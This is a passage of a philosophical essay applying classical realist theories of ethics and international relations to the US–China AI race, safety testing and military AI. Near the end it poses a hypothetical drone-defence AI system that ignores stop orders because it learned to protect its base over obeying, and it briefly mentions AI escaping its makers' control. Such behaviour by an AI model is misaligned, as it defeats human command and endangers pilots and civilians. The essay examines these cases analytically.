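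The historian Heinrich von Treitschke went further in lectures published in the 1890s. In the extract *Heinrich von Treitschke on war*, he describes states as "great national personalities" with no power above them. He argues that a state does its duty by declaring war when treaties no longer reflect the real balance of power and negotiation fails. Even he rejects the view that a state may do anything that serves its ends.

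People may value the state for itself or because other things they value depend on it. Hendrickson argues that this distinction makes no practical difference, since either view can justify extreme measures to save the state. But it does matter when protecting the state and protecting its people require different choices. Suppose the United States could greatly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by giving an international body the power to shut down its largest data centres. An agent who cared mainly about Americans' lives might advise them to accept. Someone who valued the state's independence for itself would find that much harder. Kennan might also hesitate, because he says that anyone who takes on the task of governing assumes that the state ought to be sovereign.

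### What an agent may not do

People cannot authorise an agent to do what they have no right to do themselves. Beitz points out that if the people of a country have no right to enslave a tenth of the population, their leaders have no right to do it for them. He sees no reason why the rule should be different for how a state treats foreigners. If it would be wrong for Americans acting together to cut off the power to hospitals in Shanghai to slow down a rival laboratory, it would also be wrong for their president to do it in their name.

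In *Moral skepticism and international relations* (1984), the philosopher Marshall Cohen attacks the agency argument in the same way. In the version reprinted in Kipnis and Meyers's *Political Realism And International Morality*, he compares the statesman to a company president who sells thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, to benefit shareholders, and to a Mafia hitman who kills for his employers. Cohen argues that neither has an overriding duty to do his job. He adds that responsible citizens would not hire a government on such terms, since a democratic people often wants its affairs conducted decently.

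Kennan argues that moral demands on American foreign policy often come from small, influential groups, and that a government that responds to them condemns in one country what it ignores in another. This is a good reason to distrust such demands, but it has less force when most citizens share them. If Congress required by law that new models pass safety tests before the military could use them, a president who skipped the tests would be disobeying the public he represents, and could hardly defend himself by saying that he was its agent.

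A realist can also object that governments rightly do many things that private people may not, such as taxing and imprisoning. But they do these things to people who live under their laws, and in a democracy most of those people can vote. Foreigners have given Washington no such authority. Citizens may defend themselves together against an attack, so their government may defend them, within the same limits.

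### The realist reply

Realists say that an official's role can bring duties that a private person does not have. Morgenthau borrows Abraham Lincoln's distinction between "official duty" and "personal wish". Lincoln drew it in an 1862 letter, in which he put saving the Union ahead of ending slavery, although he personally wished that everyone could be free.

A person's role also affects who bears the consequences of their scruples. A pacifist may refuse to defend himself, but a bodyguard who becomes a pacifist during an attack and refuses to fight betrays his client. Similarly, a president who gives up a military advantage for reasons of conscience endangers millions of people who may not share her view and did not agree to the risk. Critics of realism need to take this seriously, because the people who recommend restraint are rarely the only ones who would suffer if it failed.

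Even if a president's role is to put the state first, that role does not remove every moral limit. A bodyguard's job is to protect his client, but he may not grab a passer-by and use him as a shield. Like the passer-by, foreigners who might suffer from a dangerous AI system did not choose the risk, and they cannot vote the president out.

Kennan's comparison with lawyers creates another problem for realists. A defence lawyer is allowed to work single-mindedly for a guilty client partly because a prosecutor argues the other side and a judge enforces the rules. Under anarchy, nobody has the job of protecting the foreigners a government endangers. Realists usually cite the lack of a common authority as a reason to expect less of states, but here it is a reason for a government to be more careful.

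### Priority and harm

The duty to put one's own people first is easiest to accept when a government is giving out benefits. A father may pay for his daughter's tutor without paying for her classmates', but he may not break into the school's computer and lower their marks. Likewise, a government may reserve scarce computing power for its own hospitals, but it would need a much stronger reason to sabotage the computers in another country's hospitals.

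Realists sometimes treat every such reason as a victory of politics over morality. Cohen says in *Escepticismo moral en las relaciones internacionales*, a lecture he gave in Salzburg in 1986, that this comes from thinking of morality as a list of rules without exceptions. Most people think it right to lie to the Gestapo about a Jew hidden in the attic, and they don't need a special political standard to justify the lie, because one moral reason outweighs another.

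Cohen's political example is the failure of Britain and France to meet their treaty obligation to impose sanctions on Italy after it invaded Abyssinia. He isn't sure the breach was justified. If it was, he says, the reason was that they would soon have to fight fascism, perhaps with liberal civilisation at stake, and needed to preserve their strength. Mussolini could not have given that reason, though he too could have cited his country's national interest.

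Cohen agrees with realists about some hard cases but denies that the national interest settles them. He argues that even a state acting in self-defence must use no more force than it needs and keep the harm in proportion to the threat. A realist who accepts such limits can still hold that a government owes its own people more than it owes strangers, but not that this duty overrides everything it owes to strangers.

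### From survival to primacy

The agency argument moves from the survival of the state to the national interest, which can cover far more. Cohen objects that realists begin with a right of self-preservation and then use it to protect economic and ideological interests. Like Beitz, he doubts that even the original right carries over from persons to states. He notes that some American colonies and German principalities chose to give up their sovereignty, partly to be safer.

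International law once had a similar problem with self-defence. Until fairly recently, Cohen says, a state could claim self-defence when another state violated any of its legal rights. The United Nations Charter narrowed this to defending a state's territory and political independence against armed attack. By that standard, fear of losing its lead in AI sales would not give a country a claim to self-defence.

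Morgenthau would deny that the national interest is so elastic. In *The Reality of the National Interest* (1980), he argues that a rational foreign policy must treat it as an objective fact, since otherwise one opinion would be as good as another. Yet in *Politics Among Nations* he also says that the goals states pursue depend on their political and cultural context and can include almost anything. There may well be an objective answer to whether China could invade Hawaii, but it is much less clear that there is one to whether the United States needs to be three months or three years ahead of China in AI.

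Morgenthau sometimes says that a nation's own morality must constrain its interest. Beitz thinks this concession undermines the sceptical position. If moral considerations help define the national interest, critics can fault a leader for leaving them out. If they don't, Morgenthau still has to explain why the national interest should always take priority.

Kennan and Morgenthau often invoked the national interest to argue for doing less. According to *Hans Morgenthau and the National Interest* (2016), Morgenthau introduced the concept in 1949, while urging the State Department to keep negotiating with the Soviet Union. Kennan exempts a government from moral reproach for pursuing its security only if it conceives of that security reasonably and accepts that other countries' security needs are as legitimate as its own. Officials who define security as permanent superiority over China do not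 meet that condition.

### A president and a three-month lead

Suppose (the figures are invented) that an American president's advisers tell her that skipping the final safety tests on a new model would gain three months on China. They estimate that the extra lead would reduce the chance of China gaining a decisive advantage by 3 percentage points. Skipping the tests would also add 2 points to the chance of an accident that kills huge numbers of people in every country, including the United States.

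If the president counts only American interests, she should skip the tests if such an accident would be less than one and a half times as bad for Americans as a Chinese victory, and run them if it would be twice as bad. The agency argument does not require her to race, because the people she would put at risk include the Americans she acts for. It also gives her a reason to tell them, or at least their representatives in Congress, about the risk, just as a doctor may not secretly give a patient a dangerous drug even if he thinks the odds are good.

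Kennan would probably have told her to run the tests. In 1985 he named two dangers more serious than the rivalry with Moscow: war between great industrial powers and the ruin of the natural environment. He thought either would be a greater tragedy than the worst the Soviet Union could do short of nuclear war. He argued that national interest was reason enough to put these dangers first, but added a moral reason, that people had no right to stake the earth on "the comforts, the fears and the national rivalries of a single generation". An AI accident that could kill people everywhere resembles the dangers he had in mind, though he wasn't writing about AI.

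The realist case is stronger if the accident would be no worse for Americans than a Chinese victory. Skipping the tests would then make Americans safer overall, and a president who insisted on them out of concern for foreigners would leave her own citizens in greater danger.

They can reply that about 96 per cent of the people exposed to the accident live outside the United States. By Beitz's rule, she has to ask whether Americans acting together could rightly impose that risk on everyone else. Imposing a risk on others is sometimes justified. Most people accept that an ambulance may go through a red light, despite some danger to pedestrians, because a life is at stake and the driver slows down at the crossing. Some foreigners might also want her to take the risk. Many people in Taiwan, for example, could have more to fear from a Chinese victory than Americans do.

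But she would have to show that the danger from China was grave and that she had no safer way to reduce it. Perhaps engineers could run the tests on more machines and finish in a month, or the military could use the model for translation while testing continued. If saving three months would protect only American companies' market share, she could not justify the risk to people abroad, and probably not the risk to Americans either.

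If the Chinese president follows the same advice, neither side gains three months, and the citizens of both countries have to live with two untested models.

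## Moral language: is it only interest in disguise?

A president who skips safety tests is more likely to say that her country's lead is good for everyone than to say she did it for her own citizens alone. Many realists distrust statements like this. The most sceptical conclude that states' moral appeals only ever express their interests, so a rival has no reason to listen. That is the fifth premise of the argument that morality does not constrain great powers.

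### Peace as a vested interest

In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (July 1939), Carr made the classic case for suspecting that moral language disguises interest. His targets were idealists who believed that nations' interests were basically in harmony and that peace in particular benefited them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carr replied that privileged groups invoke this harmony "to justify and maintain their dominant position". A ruling class wants peace at home because peace protects its position, and in the same way, he wrote, international peace becomes "a special vested interest of predominant powers".

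Britain and France had won the First World War and held large empires, so they had good reason to want the world to stay as it was. When their statesmen condemned changing borders by force, they were defending both a principle and their own possessions. Carr expected Germany to talk about international solidarity too if it became supreme in Europe.

Carr thought that people who profit from an arrangement usually believe that what is best for them is best for everyone. Politicians do sometimes use the language of justice to hide their interests, but his argument doesn't require anyone to lie, so a speaker's obvious sincerity doesn't refute it.

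Morgenthau warned nations against identifying their own aims with the moral law that governs everyone. A government that thinks it is fighting for good will find it hard to compromise, because it sees its rival's interests as wicked. Morgenthau wanted each state to see all states, including itself, as pursuing interests, which would make it easier to respect the interests of others. But his warning makes sense only if there is a universal moral law that a nation can wrongly equate with its own aims, so it does not support the view that moral language is empty.

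Realists often call the fault Morgenthau had in mind "moralism". Beitz points out that a moralistic leader may be applying a principle that doesn't fit the case, or may be so attached to a good principle that she overlooks important facts. In both cases she is reasoning badly about morality, but it doesn't follow that she should stop reasoning about it.

### Leading for humanity's sake

Carr would have recognised much of what Americans say about AI. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety is letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. He was equating everyone's safety with American authority to write the rules. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reported that people who promote the idea of a race often present a choice between American AI with democratic values and a state-controlled Chinese alternative. *Shared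 (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, describes how Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, linked American values to lightly regulated AI by talking about small businesses. The study describes this as odd, since the largest technology companies keep buying AI start-ups or hiring away their founders.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more careful case in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He proposed an "entente" of allied democracies that would build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu describes the plan critically in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In her summary, authoritarian countries could either become liberal democracies and share in AI's economic benefits, or face a superior, AI-equipped military.

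A follower of Carr would notice that chip controls also hold back Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic. The offer of benefits resembles Carr's own advice, because he thought that those who gain most from an international order can keep it only by making it tolerable to those who gain least. But under the entente the leading countries would decide what to concede and what to ask for in return, and the Chinese Communist Party would probably take their terms as a demand that it give up power.

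Other critics challenge the plan's assumptions. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, which discusses Amodei's essay, objects that the argument for racing looks simple but depends on several unstated premises, including that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues, who also cite Amodei's essay, raise doubts about Aschenbrenner's similar plan. They question whether Washington could intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable consequences, and whether an American government would really use its lead to improve safety. These objections would be just as strong if Amodei had nothing to gain from chip controls.

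Chinese appeals to shared benefit invite the same suspicion. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan that called for "global solidarity" in developing safe and fair AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who want more cooperation with Beijing, acknowledge in The Wire China that China gains soft power and goodwill from the AI models it lets anyone download, and that Chinese developers benefit when people elsewhere build on these models. The models often censor politically sensitive topics. China also cannot buy the best chips, so it has an obvious interest in the principle that technology should be shared. Xi Jinping was blunter in 2018, when he told China to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

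### Who gains from "the race"?

Realist language can disguise interests too, though realists tend to think it doesn't. People use phrases like "we have no choice" and "the race", which sound like plain descriptions, to recommend policies, and some of them profit from those policies. An official who says he has no choice also avoids having to defend his decision.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, wrote in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of China racing towards superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). In April 2026 he, Liu and two colleagues followed this with the paper "When the Chips Are Down", on how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. Liu based much of her Transformer article on that work, and the cases below come from it.

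| Who | What they said | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2017 | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook, 2018 | Restrictions on facial recognition would put America behind China | Lighter regulation |
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | The country that brings AI into warfare fastest wins | More military spending on AI |
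| A campaign funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | A safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of a California law requiring safety tests |
| Anthropic | China could overtake America economically and militarily | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser controls on chip exports |

The last two rows are the most revealing because Anthropic and Nvidia both appealed to the contest with China but asked for opposite policies. If the same appeal can support both policies, it can't do much to show which is right. A policy researcher in Washington told Liu it was an "open secret" that people there can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

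Among the speakers, Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion while it was warning about China, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million. An American intelligence official who looked into Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project concluded that it was just a sales pitch. More recently, a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos that cast China as a technological threat, according to a WIRED report cited in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026).

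This is good evidence that race talk has served interests, but it doesn't show that the talk is false. Showing that requires evidence about China, and Liu and her colleagues have some. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Liu found no sign that Beijing was gathering the country's computing power for one large project. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

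The case has gaps. A government with a secret programme would not describe it in a five-year plan, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. China could also compete hard for military or commercial advantage without aiming at superintelligence. The evidence counts against the claim that Beijing is sprinting for a decisive advantage, but it gives much less reason to doubt that China and the United States are rivals in AI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that they are. Contributors to Lawfare argue, on different grounds, that "race" is the wrong word because military AI has no finish line and rivals quickly copy each other's discoveries.

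Liu's critics could use Carr's method on her too. She discloses that Transformer's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the think tanks whose ideas shaped American chip controls. She agrees that some people who warn about China are sincere. Neither her funders nor Palantir's contracts can settle whether she is right about China, because that depends on what the Chinese government is doing.

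### What hypocrisy depends on

Carr argues that because people misuse universal values, no values are universal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't follow. A butcher who rests his thumb on the scale hasn't shown that meat has no weight. His trick works only because customers trust scales, and an inspector can catch him only because the meat has a true weight. A government that claims to act for humanity likewise expects its listeners to think that acting for humanity is good.

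Walzer replies to realism by comparing moral language with the language of strategy. A general who panics and flees can describe his flight as part of a clever plan, because he knows the vocabulary of strategy as well as a competent commander does. Nobody concludes that strategic terms are meaningless, since other officers know roughly what a planned withdrawal looks like and can compare it with what he did. Walzer thinks moral terms also have shared meanings, which limit what a speaker can say with them and still be believed.

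If a government says its autonomous weapons are "under human control", critics can ask how long the operator has to approve each strike. If the answer is two seconds, with hundreds of targets an hour, most people will say the government is abusing the phrase. The government could describe the weapons differently, but then it would lose the approval it was hoping for.

Walzer uses moral terms in this way himself. During the 1991 Gulf War, American officials compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler. Walzer calls this propaganda because the allies did not act on it. They stopped once they had driven Iraq out of Kuwait and left Saddam in power, although nobody could have imagined a negotiated peace with Hitler. In 2003 Washington argued that Saddam's regime was inherently aggressive and murderous. Walzer agreed that the regime was brutal but denied that this justified an invasion, since Iraq was not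 then attacking a neighbour or massacring its people. He had to take the official argument's moral terms seriously in order to reject it.

A cynic who would find a selfish motive in anything a company did learns nothing about the company by finding one. If the company accepts a military contract, the cynic can say it wants the money, and if it turns one down, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms, the cynic can say it wants a reputation for virtue. Either explanation may be true in a particular case.

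Carr did not hold to the extreme view. He wrote that "pure realism" can offer only "a naked struggle for power which makes any kind of international society impossible", and he tried to describe a better order to replace the one he had discredited. According to the encyclopedia entry, this was inconsistent, because he now needed principles that people in different cultures could share, after denying that there were any. He seems to have thought that suspicion was useful for exposing false claims but not for deciding what to do next.

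### When cultures disagree

A sceptic may drop the charge of hypocrisy and argue from moral disagreement instead. Societies rank goods differently, and some sacrifice individual freedom to collective goals more readily than others. An American might say that AI should never help the police track a whole population, while a Chinese official might say that public order comes first. If no ranking is better than another, an international morality could include only what every society accepts, and that might be too little to settle any serious dispute.

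Beitz thinks that disagreements about ranking are often a reason to revise a principle rather than abandon it. People in rich countries may have defended individual rights without thinking enough about what poor countries need to develop, and they should listen when others tell them so.

Sometimes the disagreement is deeper, and the two sides don't count the same things as moral reasons. Beitz says that in such cases people must eventually go with the conception of morality that seems most reasonable after they have learned what they can from others. As in his answer to Kennan, he doesn't require everyone to agree. He also notes that people within one country can disagree just as deeply, so relativism is no special problem for international ethics.

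A Chinese philosopher, however, could follow Beitz's advice and reach the opposite conclusion about surveillance with equal confidence. Beitz can answer that both should then give their arguments and see which hold up, but he cannot guarantee that they will ever agree. Even so, relativism does not exempt a state from morality. If each society's morality binds its own members, an American president is bound by American morality, which forbids killing foreign civilians for convenience.

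The two governments also share more moral vocabulary on AI than the argument suggests. Li's plan called for "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness", and Trump's June memorandum called for reliable and controllable systems. They may mean different things by these words. By "controllable", a censor in Beijing may mean that a chatbot avoids forbidden subjects, while an American engineer may mean that it stops when told to. But the governments could find that out by asking each other, and neither has said it would be acceptable to deploy a system nobody can control.

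### How much distrust is reasonable?

Carr and Morgenthau are right that a government is a poor judge of whether its own advantage is good for the world. One way to check is to swap the countries' names. Few Americans would accept it if Li said that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than China set the standard, so Bessent needs to explain why his version is better. Amodei's reason is that democracies answer to their citizens. This is more than national pride, because it could count against the United States if it stopped being a democracy. But it doesn't resolve the factual doubts about his plan or explain why people outside the entente, who could not vote in any of its member countries, should trust it with that much power.

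Dismissing all moral claims has drawbacks too. The encyclopedia entry criticises Carr for writing about Nazi Germany as if it were an ordinary country that territorial concessions might satisfy. Someone who hears only interests in every government's speeches will struggle to notice when one government is much more dangerous than another.

A speaker's motive does not decide whether he is right. If an American targeting system mistook farmers for soldiers and killed forty of them, a Chinese diplomat might condemn the attack at the United Nations to embarrass Washington, and his own government might be building a similar system. Washington would be entitled to point that out, but it would still have to account for killing the farmers.

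## Responsibility: moral judgement within prudence

The classical realists who made prudence part of political morality held that a leader should answer for the results of his actions. The best-known version of this idea comes from the German sociologist Max Weber.

### Weber's two ethics

Weber's *Politics as a Vocation* began as a lecture to students in Munich in January 1919, two months after Germany's defeat and revolution. Weber argues that ethics applies to politics, but that the ethics of politics differs from that of other activities because its decisive means is violence.

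Weber contrasts two ways of acting morally. Someone who follows an ethic of conviction ("ethic of ultimate ends" in the English translation) does what is right in itself and leaves the outcome to God. If the outcome is bad, he blames the world or other people's stupidity. Weber's example is a revolutionary trade unionist. If you show him that his action will set back his own class, he won't care, because he feels responsible only for keeping the flame of protest alive. Someone who follows an ethic of responsibility answers for the foreseeable results of what he does. A responsible politician allows for people's ordinary failings because he has no right to assume that others will be good or competent, so he can't blame them for failures he could foresee.

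A saint may follow the Sermon on the Mount and refuse to resist evil by force. Weber says that a politician who does so becomes responsible for the victory of evil. But force has effects that its user cannot control. A leader needs followers and has to reward them, often with power, spoils or revenge, so what he achieves depends on their motives as well as his own. Similarly, a president who enters an AI race to protect democracy will need contractors, generals and officials, and some of them will have their own reasons to keep the race going.

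Weber says that no ethics can establish when, or how far, a good end justifies dangerous means. He also denies that responsibility amounts to "unprincipled opportunism", though people often take him to mean that a good end justifies whatever a responsible politician does. He criticises socialists who, during the First World War, preferred several more years of fighting followed by revolution to immediate peace without revolution. He expected their revolution to produce only another capitalist economy, and thought that even a convinced socialist might reject an end that demanded such means.

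Weber also distrusted anyone who promised that one last act of violence would end all violence. He compared such people to the German officers who told their men before every offensive that this one would bring victory and peace. An official who says that one unrestrained sprint to superintelligence will make the world permanently safe deserves the same suspicion.

Near the end of the lecture, Weber describes a mature person who feels responsible for consequences and yet at some point says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." The words, traditionally attributed to Martin Luther, express conviction. Weber concludes that the ethics of conviction and responsibility complement each other and that a person with a true calling for politics needs both. He doesn't say when such a person should refuse to compromise further. An official might accept years of compromise over AI weapons and then resign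 rather than approve one that nobody can switch off. Weber could respect her for that, provided she had faced the likelihood that her successor would approve it.

### Niebuhr and Morgenthau

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian, argued in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) that groups are worse than individuals at restraining their selfishness. Patriotism makes this worse, because citizens' unselfish loyalty adds to the power of a selfish nation. An engineer who takes a pay cut to work on military AI may be making a real sacrifice, but that doesn't make her country's aims any nobler. Lebow, in *The Tragic Vision of Politics*, finds a similar idea in Morgenthau, who thought that law and ethics stop people from pursuing power for themselves, so they transfer that desire to the nation, where what would look ignoble in a person looks patriotic.

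Niebuhr thought Christian pacifists naive about politics, but he did not think necessity made violence innocent. Scheuerman, in *What Cosmopolitans Can Learn from Classical Realists*, cites a commentator who says that for Niebuhr political actors still "stand under judgment from a higher ethic", whose norm is Christian love. On this view, a leader who does a necessary wrong remains guilty of it. If a navy had no better option than to jam a rival's drones, and the jamming also brought down a rescue helicopter, its government would still owe the crew's families an admission and compensation.

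According to Scheuerman, Morgenthau adopted Weber's ethic of responsibility but joined it to a universal moral standard, which was not quite what Weber had intended. Morgenthau held that a good action treats people as ends in themselves and not merely as means. He also thought that politics always involves using people, so leaders can never fully meet this standard and can only keep their violations of it to a minimum.

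Morgenthau's fourth principle of realism is that universal moral principles "must be filtered through the concrete circumstances of time and place", so the same moral principle can require different things in different situations. A duty to spare civilians may require human approval for every strike when an AI system selects targets in a city. It may not require approval for a ship's automatic gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, where no civilians are nearby and a human would be too slow.

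Morgenthau also denied that good motives make a good policy. He thought that Neville Chamberlain sincerely wanted peace and cared less about personal power than many other British prime ministers, but that his appeasement helped make the Second World War inevitable. Churchill had narrower motives but morally and politically better policies. By the same reasoning, a laboratory's sincere wish to make AI safe does not show that its entry into the race will make anyone safer.

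### What prudence asks of a leader

A prudent leader has to find out what effects her policy is having. In a later edition of *Politics Among Nations*, Morgenthau described how American leaders failed to do so in Indochina. They began with a simplistic picture of the world, refused to correct it, and used intelligence to make the facts fit the policy. They also felt an urge to do something, which gave them the illusion of control. Officials who receive a report that China's best model is a year behind, and ask only how soon it might catch up, also risk refusing to correct their picture of the world and using intelligence to make the facts fit their policy.

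She also has to consider how her actions look to a rival with its own interests. Beijing may see a defensive AI system in Guam as preparation for a first strike. She can ask why Beijing would think so without agreeing, and the answer may suggest an easier way to reassure it.

Prudence rules out crusades, partly because even a great power has limited means. Morgenthau complained that if universal democracy were the standard for policy, Korea would matter as much to the United States as Mexico. A government that tried to stop every authoritarian state from using AI for policing would soon run out of influence, which it might need to get help with a more dangerous problem. Morgenthau also warned against zeal, using Robespierre as his example. He considered Robespierre one of the most virtuous men who ever lived, judged by his motives, but thought this virtue led him to kill people less virtuous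 than himself.

Sometimes every option is bad, and the leader must choose the least evil one and admit that it is evil. Morgenthau said that realism should not make politics look more morally satisfying than it is. He quoted Lincoln, who said that if events proved him wrong, ten angels swearing he was right would make no difference. In an AI programme, taking responsibility for a decision might mean recording who approved it and why, and letting a later inquiry see the record.

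### How nuclear weapons changed the national interest

Nuclear weapons led several classical realists to doubt that a state could still protect its people by its own strength. Morgenthau already regarded the link between interest and the nation-state as a product of history that larger political units might one day replace. After 1945 he came to think that survival required such a change. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

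1. A government's first task is to keep its people alive.
2. In a full nuclear war it could not do so, even if it were the stronger side.
3. Therefore the national interest requires institutions that can control nuclear weapons, even at some cost to sovereignty.

According to Scheuerman, Morgenthau concluded in *Politics Among Nations* that modern war had made the system of sovereign states obsolete. He considered a world state unattainable at the time but a necessary long-term goal for anyone who wanted humanity to survive. In *The Purpose of American Politics* (1960), he supported an international agency with far-reaching authority over nuclear energy and weapons. In 1975 he wrote in *The New Republic* that the American national interest itself required supranational institutions to do what states no longer could.

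Morgenthau (1964), in *The Four Paradoxes of Nuclear Strategy*, complained that governments still thought in pre-nuclear terms. They relied on force they were afraid to use, and looked for ways to fight a nuclear war without its predictable results. They built more weapons while trying to stop the arms race, and kept up an alliance policy that the bomb had made obsolete. In a 1961 essay quoted by Krepon (2018), he called the assumption that nuclear war's absurdity would prevent it "the height of thoughtless optimism".

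Herz, who named the security dilemma, reached a similar conclusion by asking what had made states sovereign. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), he wrote that students of politics were in "a strange predicament", because they heard that nuclear stalemate had ruled out major war while the arms race went on unabated. Stirk's *John H. Herz* (2005) explains the theory Herz developed in a 1959 book. A state had been sovereign because its armies and defences formed a "hard shell" around its territory. Nuclear weapons bypassed that shell, so a state could make itself fully secure only by eliminating its rival, which would be suicide. Herz added that leaders might start an all-out war anyway, because people are not always rational.

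Stirk says that Mearsheimer misrepresents Herz when he concludes from the security dilemma that the best defence is a good offence. Herz himself advised caution, saying that the two Cold War blocs should respect the existing lines between them, even where they would never agree on who had a legal right to the territory.

In 1968 Herz called his earlier essay on the demise of the territorial state somewhat rash and pointed to signs that states were recovering their old role. He was not confident that they would succeed, but he now thought the alternative was "genuine, raw chaos" rather than a government above states.

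Many readers have found Morgenthau's views on world government contradictory, since states that pursue power seem unlikely to hand it over. The review essay *Echoes of a Forgotten Past* notes that these views have long baffled people who study him, and the political scientist James Speer attributed them in 1965 to theoretical confusion. Morgenthau did not expect states to give up their power soon. Scheuerman explains that classical realists thought a world government would need the support of a world society, which signing a charter could not create. Morgenthau therefore favoured smaller steps, such as European integration and joint agencies for practical tasks that states could not perform well alone.

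His answer is consistent, but it leaves a long and dangerous wait. A powerful state might try to shorten it by imposing its own order. Craig, who has asked whether preventing nuclear war requires a world state, warns that illiberal nuclear powers would reject any solution that amounted to a Pax Americana. China would probably object in the same way to an AI agency that the United States controlled.

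If advanced AI could escape its makers' control and kill people everywhere, Morgenthau's argument would apply to it too, since no army could keep the danger outside a country's borders. But the nuclear argument began after people had seen the weapon's effects at Hiroshima. An AI catastrophe is still a forecast, so a realist who wants an international AI agency has to persuade governments of the danger before a catastrophe happens. Morgenthau's preference for small practical steps suggests starting with tasks such as reporting serious accidents, which governments could accept while still disagreeing about the larger risk.

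### Yan Xuetong: morality as a source of power

Yan Xuetong, a scholar of international relations at Tsinghua University, calls his theory "moral realism", which is unrelated to the metaethical view of that name. In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019), he argues that differences in political leadership explain why some rising states overtake dominant ones. He treats leadership as a multiplier of a state's other resources, so a country with a large economy and army can still lose influence if it is badly led. A leading state that keeps its word and follows accepted norms gains what he calls strategic credibility, so allies trust its promises and other states accept its lead with less coercion. Yan draws on ancient Chinese thinkers such as Xunzi, who ranked humane authority above hegemony, and hegemony above rule by force.

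Under the theory, a great power has a practical reason to accept some limits on its use of AI. If American and Chinese companies both offer to run the cargo systems of Indonesia's ports, the Indonesian government will worry that the supplier's government might spy through the software or switch it off during a dispute. If a government has a record of doing either, its companies will find it harder to win such contracts, and the government may also lose the support of friendly countries.

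Yan thinks morality matters mainly because it helps a state to lead, while Morgenthau treats it as a standard for judging the pursuit of power, one that may require a state to give some power up. Lebow shows that Morgenthau also thought policies that fit the prevailing moral code win support more easily, which brings him closer to Yan. But Morgenthau believed that states refuse to do some things even when they would be expedient. Credibility gives a weaker reason to refuse when nobody will find out, since a hidden back door in the port software does not damage the supplier's reputation until someone discovers it. Yan could fairly reply that great powers are bad at keeping such secrets for long.

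Morgenthau would also have worried about the idea of humane authority, because a state that thinks its moral conduct entitles it to lead can easily conclude that whatever helps it lead is moral.

### A faulty system and a rival that may not wait

Imagine an air force with an AI system that directs drones against incoming aircraft. It usually does better than human controllers, but in a few tests it continued an attack after an order to stop, apparently because it had learned to put protecting the base ahead of obeying. Engineers need six months to correct this. A rival may field a similar system sooner, and the official in charge has to decide what to do. Under an ethic of responsibility, she must estimate:

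- how likely the rival is to field its system within six months, and whether her decision would make it hurry;
- how many more people would die if war came while only the rival had such a system;
- how often the fault would appear in real operations, and whether every copy would fail at once;
- whether operators could notice a failure in time to stop it;
- how the rival would interpret an accidental attack;
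- whether a more limited use of the system would give most of the benefit.

She must also ask who would suffer if she was wrong.

| What goes wrong | Who bears it |
|---|---|
| War comes while only the rival has a system | Her own soldiers, and civilians in any ally the rival attacks |
| Her system shoots down a civilian aircraft | Passengers and crew, perhaps from countries outside the dispute |
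| Her system ignores a recall near friendly aircraft | Her own pilots |
| The rival mistakes an accident for an attack | People in both countries and their neighbours |
| The rival rushes out a faulty system in response | Anyone near either side's forces |

Some invented numbers show how the estimates interact. In this example, there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival fields its system first, and a 10 per cent chance of war during the six months. If she lacked the system in that war, 2,000 more of her own soldiers would die. Waiting therefore adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 2,000, or 100 expected deaths.

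If she fields the system now, there is a 2 per cent chance that it shoots down an airliner with 200 people aboard, and some chance *e* that the shootdown starts a war that kills 100,000. The expected deaths are 0.02 × (200 + 100,000*e*), or 4 + 2,000*e*. She could also let the system recommend targets while human controllers decide whether to fire. In this example, that option would give half the military benefit and carry a tenth of the accident risk.

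| Option | Expected deaths if *e* is 2% | Expected deaths if *e* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wait six months | 100 | 100 |
| Field it fully now | 44 | 204 |
| Field it with human controllers | 54 | 70 |

Full deployment is best only if *e* is below about 2.6 per cent, and nobody has good data on *e*. Keeping human controllers leads to 10 more expected deaths in the optimistic case and 134 fewer in the pessimistic one, so a cautious official would probably keep them.

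The comparison also depends on whose deaths she counts. Suppose *e* is 10 per cent, the airliner carries only foreigners, and half of those killed in the war would be from her own country. If she counts only her own side's dead, the toll is 100 for both waiting and full deployment. Full deployment is worse than waiting only if she also counts foreign deaths.

She could make a reasonable choice that ends badly, and that alone would not make her reckless. She would be reckless if she fielded the system without trying to measure the fault, or assumed the rival would deploy because a contractor said so. It would also be reckless to rely on a tired operator to catch every failure within five seconds, since Weber's politician must allow for ordinary human weakness. So would hiding the fault from the commanders who would use the system, or fielding it with no way to withdraw it.

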